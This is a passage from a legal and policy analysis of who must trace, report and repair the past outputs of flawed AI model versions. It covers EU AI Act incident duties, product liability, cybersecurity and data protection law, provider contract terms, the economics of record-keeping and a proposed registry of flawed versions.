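Schnurr argues that the duty should bind only suppliers with a direct contract for the high-risk system, and that information should pass from one contract to the next. This would spare the search engine from duties to companies it has no contract with. But in the hiring example, the software company's contract is with the cloud platform, so the model's provider would owe the software company nothing directly. Schnurr accepts that Article 25 largely does not address duties further up the chain and asks for guidance on them. The paper appeared in a series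 supported by CERRE's members, which include Apple and Microsoft. Schnurr alone is responsible for its views, though large suppliers would benefit from the narrower reading.

Under the European Commission's text of Article 26 of the EU AI Act, deployers must monitor high-risk systems. If they have reason to think that normal use presents a risk, they must stop using the system and tell the authorities and the builder or distributor. They must also tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, but they don't have to tell those people later that the system was faulty at the time.

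The EU AI Act comes closest to covering past outputs in its definition of a serious incident, which includes malfunctions that lead to harm indirectly and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A hiring system that unlawfully rejected applicants because of their ethnicity could therefore cause a serious incident through its recommendations alone. Article 73 gives the builder at most 15 days from learning of an incident to report it, 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. An infringement can be widespread if the same operator commits the same unlawful practice in three member states at once, which a flawed model version could easily cause.

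After reporting, the builder must investigate, assess the risk from the incident and take corrective action. As part of that assessment, a careful authority could ask how many other applicants the same version had rejected, though nothing in the article requires the builder to list them. The builder must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. That rule helps tracers, because a quick repair can destroy the faulty configuration.

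Schnurr points out that suppliers have no separate duty to help with these investigations, so a model provider has to help only as far as its Article 25 agreement requires. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's account of the Commission's draft guidance, reports that the deployer takes over the builder's reporting duties if it can't reach the builder, for example when the builder doesn't answer within 24 hours.

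### Which of these duties apply now?

Articles 20, 25 and 26 don't apply yet. They are among the high-risk rules that the amendments postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

The delay doesn't formally cover Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incidents, which are in a different chapter. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those delayed, so the two articles presumably have little practical effect until those rules apply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan that Article 72 requires. The template could usefully include a question about how builders would identify the outputs of a faulty version.

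Even in 2028, many systems will still be exempt from the duties. A system that goes on the market before the duties take effect for it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. If it does, builders of exempt systems have a small perverse incentive to keep a flawed model and patch around it.

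Two parts of the Act matter sooner. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. This duty began in August 2025 and applies to the model itself, whatever customers use it for. The amendments also give the AI Office power over systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with some exceptions. The Office can order such a company to retain the data and documents needed to check its compliance, which could stop logs from expiring during an investigation. Because this power exists to enforce the Act, a coding flaw that broke none of the Act's rules would not justify using it.

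Schnurr notes that for AI systems outside the high-risk category, the EU's general market surveillance law already requires a company to inform authorities if it has reason to believe its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The law does not require the company to monitor its system for such risks.

### Laws that reach outputs from another direction

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a person injured by a defective program can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. Manufacturers are also liable for defects that arise later from updates they control or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update.

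The Directive's recitals treat a program's source code by itself as information, not software. Code written by a model is therefore probably not a product, but an app containing that code is, and the app's manufacturer is liable for it. Courts will have to decide whether the model's provider counts as the manufacturer of a component when the app contains the model's output but not the model.

Compensation under the Directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover a wrongly refused loan or job, or a company's own cost of replacing bad code. A claimant can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and a manufacturer that refuses risks a presumption that its product was defective. Disclosure only covers evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, which gives manufacturers less reason to create records.

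The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as phone apps and routers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any security flaw in their products that they learn attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning this, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must also inform affected users. Manufacturers' other duties under the Act start on 11 December 2027.

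If a coding model writes the same security flaw into a thousand apps and attackers find it in one of them, that app's maker has to warn its own users. The reporting duty doesn't require the maker to say which model wrote the code or to tell the model's provider, so the other 999 makers may never hear that their apps share the flaw. Adding a field to the report for the code's suspected origin would let the authorities notice the pattern.

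The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closest to requiring a forward trace. An organisation must take reasonable steps to correct inaccurate personal data. When it corrects data at a person's request, it must also tell everyone to whom it disclosed the old version, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An employer whose screening model wrongly recorded an applicant's licence as expired could have to correct the record and inform the recruitment agency that received it. These duties are already in force and apply whichever model or person made the mistake. They don't cover code or documents that contain no personal data.

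In the United States, a manufacturer that corrects or removes a medical device to reduce a health risk must report this to the FDA within 10 working days of starting. The FDA counts inspecting a device and monitoring patients as corrections, so a correction can cover people who have already been treated. Makers of laboratory tests often go further and write to customers asking them to consider reviewing results they have already reported. A maker of image-reading AI could similarly ask hospitals to have radiologists re-read the scans that a particular software version processed between two dates.

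State laws on the largest AI models require developers to report safety incidents to the state. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act, due to start on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. California's definition focuses on catastrophic risk and covers an intruder changing a model's weights only if this results in death or bodily injury. An attacker who poisoned a model to write code with security holes might therefore cause no reportable incident until somebody was hurt, and the report would go to the state rather than to the customers holding the code.

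| Law | Status on 5 December 2026 | Does it reach past outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 20, 25 and 26 | Start in December 2027 or August 2028 | No, only the system |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Formally in force, with little effect until the high-risk rules start | Possibly, through the risk assessment after an incident |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Only once an output is part of a product that does harm |
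| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force | Code in a product, if attackers exploit a hole in it |
| GDPR | In force | Yes, for inaccurate personal data |
| US device corrections and removals | In force | Partly, through patient monitoring |
| California and New York frontier laws | In force; due on 1 January 2027 | No |

### What the contracts say

Customers of a hosted model depend mostly on their contracts. The standard commercial terms of Anthropic and OpenAI make the customer responsible for checking that an output suits its purpose. They generally exclude any guarantee of accurate answers and cap each side's liability at about what the customer paid in the previous year. A start-up that spent $3,000 on a coding model that year could therefore recover little of a $500,000 repair bill.

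The terms promise notice of some events, such as a model's retirement. The GDPR also requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to report a breach of that data to the customer without undue delay. A provider that leaks a customer's prompts must therefore warn the customer, but it has no comparable standard duty if it has given the customer corrupted answers for a month.

Both companies have accepted responsibility for one kind of defect in old outputs. They offer, subject to conditions, to defend business customers against claims that an output infringes copyright. This suggests that providers will take on a defined risk if enough customers insist on it. A duty to notify would cost them much less, because they wouldn't have to pay for the harm.

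A useful clause would commit the provider to warn the customer within a few days of confirming a flaw, state the flaw window, list the affected request IDs and pause deletion of the relevant logs. Large customers can ask for this now, but the best hope for small ones is probably a standard form. Article 25 allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for contracts between builders and suppliers, and Schnurr recommends separating the information that a supplier must send unprompted from the information it gives on request. Notice of a flaw must be unprompted, because a customer can't ask about a flaw it doesn't know about. The model terms are meant for high-risk systems, but other customers can copy them.

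### The incentive to keep records

Economists who study food have asked why companies would pay for records that could be used against them. *Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality* (Pouliot and Sumner, 2008) models a chain of farms, marketing companies and consumers, where either a farm or a marketer can make the food unsafe. Better tracing raises the cost of liability for whoever caused the problem, which gives them a reason to supply safer food. If consumers often can't tell which marketer sold them the food, farms also have less reason to be careful, because few complaints reach them.

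The same reasoning applies to an AI model. If an injured person can identify the product behind the harm with probability a, and the product's maker can identify the model version with probability b, the provider can expect to answer for

expected liability = a × b × harm

With a at 80% and b at 10%, a flaw that does $1 million of harm costs the provider $80,000 on average, even if courts always hold it fully liable, so the provider would rationally spend no more than that on preventing the flaw. If builders recorded model versions well enough to raise b to 70%, the provider's average cost would be $560,000. Builders' poor records therefore protect the provider, and a provider that returns detailed codes with every answer makes it easier to bring claims against itself. Because the benefits of good records go largely to other people, companies will tend to keep fewer records than would be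 best for society.

Hobbs (2004), in *Information Asymmetry and the Role of Traceability Systems*, gives reasons for companies to want tracing anyway. It can reduce the cost of a food scare, because a company recalls fewer products and can show when a supplier caused the fault. Tracing also strengthens the incentive that liability law gives companies to produce safe food.

Keeping detailed records can reduce a builder's review costs but increase its liability. For example, a hypothetical builder has 50,000 AI outputs in its product, faces a 5% chance each year of a serious model flaw, and could keep detailed records for $10,000 a year. Records would narrow a review from 50,000 outputs to 2,000. At $20 an output, this would save $960,000 per flaw, or $48,000 a year on average. But records would also help claimants. If the builder would pay 10% of $2 million in claims without records and 60%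 with them, keeping records would add $1 million in liability per flaw, or $50,000 a year on average.

| Builder's situation | Yearly saving on review | Yearly extra liability | Cost of records | Net gain from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears all the claims it pays | $48,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | −$12,000 |
| Recovers half of them from the model's provider, thanks to the records | $48,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $18,000 |
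| Recovers half, but would never have reviewed the outputs | $0 | $20,000 | $10,000 | −$30,000 |

Records that narrow a review save the builder money only if it would otherwise have reviewed everything. A food company usually has to recall a dangerous product, so narrowing the recall is worth a lot to it. Nobody can currently force a company to recall its AI-written code, and many companies would wait to see whether anything went wrong. Builders are also less likely than food companies to recover their costs from a supplier at fault, because standard AI contracts cap what the supplier pays. The case that companies will keep too few records is therefore stronger for AI than for food.

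Some companies will keep records for other reasons, such as measuring how much their AI tools achieve. The example also leaves out reputation, which might matter more to a bank than any of these sums. Still, two changes would greatly improve the incentive. One is a duty to review affected outputs, which would make the saving real. The other is protection for companies that keep records and act on them, such as a lower penalty for a builder that warned its customers promptly.

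### Ways to divide the work

Today the duty to trace, notify and repair falls almost entirely on the deployer by default, and there is a decent argument for this. The deployer chose to use the model, knows which outputs matter and can check them before relying on them. Developers are supposed to review code whether or not a model wrote it, and a provider responsible for every use might charge far more or refuse risky customers.

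The argument fails for information the deployer can't get. Even a diligent Sonnet 4 customer could not have found out which of its requests went to the wrong servers in August 2025. Having each deployer investigate separately is also wasteful. If 10,000 deployers each spend $5,000 finding out whether a rumoured flaw affected them, they spend $50 million in total, when the provider could answer most of them with one search of its logs.

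Request IDs allow a better division of duties, in which the provider lists the affected requests and the deployer finds the resulting artifacts. The deployer also decides what to repair, because it knows whether a suspect file runs a payment system or a staff quiz.

The main objection is that this relies on the provider to admit the flaw, date it honestly and publish something that lawyers may later quote. A duty to notify would need a definite trigger, such as confirmation that a fault degraded some stated share of requests, and a penalty for failing to notify. Providers may also fear revealing how their servers are arranged. Schnurr suggests letting a trusted third party verify sensitive information. Here, the provider could give an independent body the list of affected IDs, and customers could send theirs to be matched.

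Intermediaries may also fail to pass notices on. If a notice goes from the provider to a cloud platform, then to a builder, then to a deployer, and each of the three handoffs succeeds 80% of the time, only 51% of deployers receive it. In 2024, some of DigiCert's resellers failed to pass on its warning. Schnurr's chain of contracts suits routine documents, which can wait a week, but urgent notices should also go directly to the public.

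A public registry of flawed model versions could follow the example of CVE, the catalogue that gives each published software vulnerability a common reference number. Schnurr favours an industry database of AI incidents, like those in aviation and cybersecurity, with standard report forms, and observes that existing databases rely largely on user reports. A registry for tracing would need to list versions rather than incidents, and each entry would give the model version, the flaw window, the conditions that trigger the flaw and a way to check for it.

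How well this works depends on the flaw. An entry for DeepSeek-R1 could include the hash of the weights, the kinds of prompts that make its code worse and a set of test prompts, and any deployer could act on it. An entry for Claude's misrouting could include little more than a model name and dates, so it would have to refer customers to the provider's list.

Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a flaw. Every model makes mistakes, so a registry that accepted any complaint would soon list every model and help no one. CVE often lets software makers assign ID numbers to flaws in their own products, and outsiders can request a number too. A model registry needs both routes, since outsiders found the flaw in DeepSeek-R1. As with any published pattern, an entry about a security hole should wait until a repair exists.

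### Open weights

The publisher of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 cannot withdraw the copies or tell who is running them. The law is lenient on many such publishers. The amended AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules. The Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds the software into a commercial product can still be liable for that product.

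Article 25 is stricter. Its exemption for open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models, so lawmakers evidently wanted the publishers of such models to help the builders of high-risk systems. But the article requires written agreements, and a builder that downloaded a model from a public website has nobody to sign one with. Under Schnurr's reading, which requires a direct contract, the publisher would usually owe that builder nothing, and excluding general-purpose models from the exemption would have little effect.

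The publisher can still reasonably be expected to put a warning where people download the model, keep the flawed files available to investigators under their original hash, and release the prompts that expose the flaw. Deleting the files would be a mistake because copies would survive elsewhere without the warning.

The hosting site can reach more people than the publisher can. Sites such as Hugging Face have accounts for everyone who has uploaded a model derived from the flawed one, and many uploaders name the parent model. The site could warn those uploaders automatically, even if the publisher had vanished or had planted the flaw. The warning wouldn't reach people who downloaded the weights anonymously or got them from a friend.

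For copies of open-weight models, the duty has to fall on whoever runs the model. A deployer that serves open weights itself also takes on the provider's job of logging which weights produced each output. It should regularly check the hashes of its models against a public registry, much as companies already check their software against lists of known vulnerabilities. A bank can be expected to do this, but a hobbyist who runs a model at home probably won't. The AI Act also exempts people from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal purposes.
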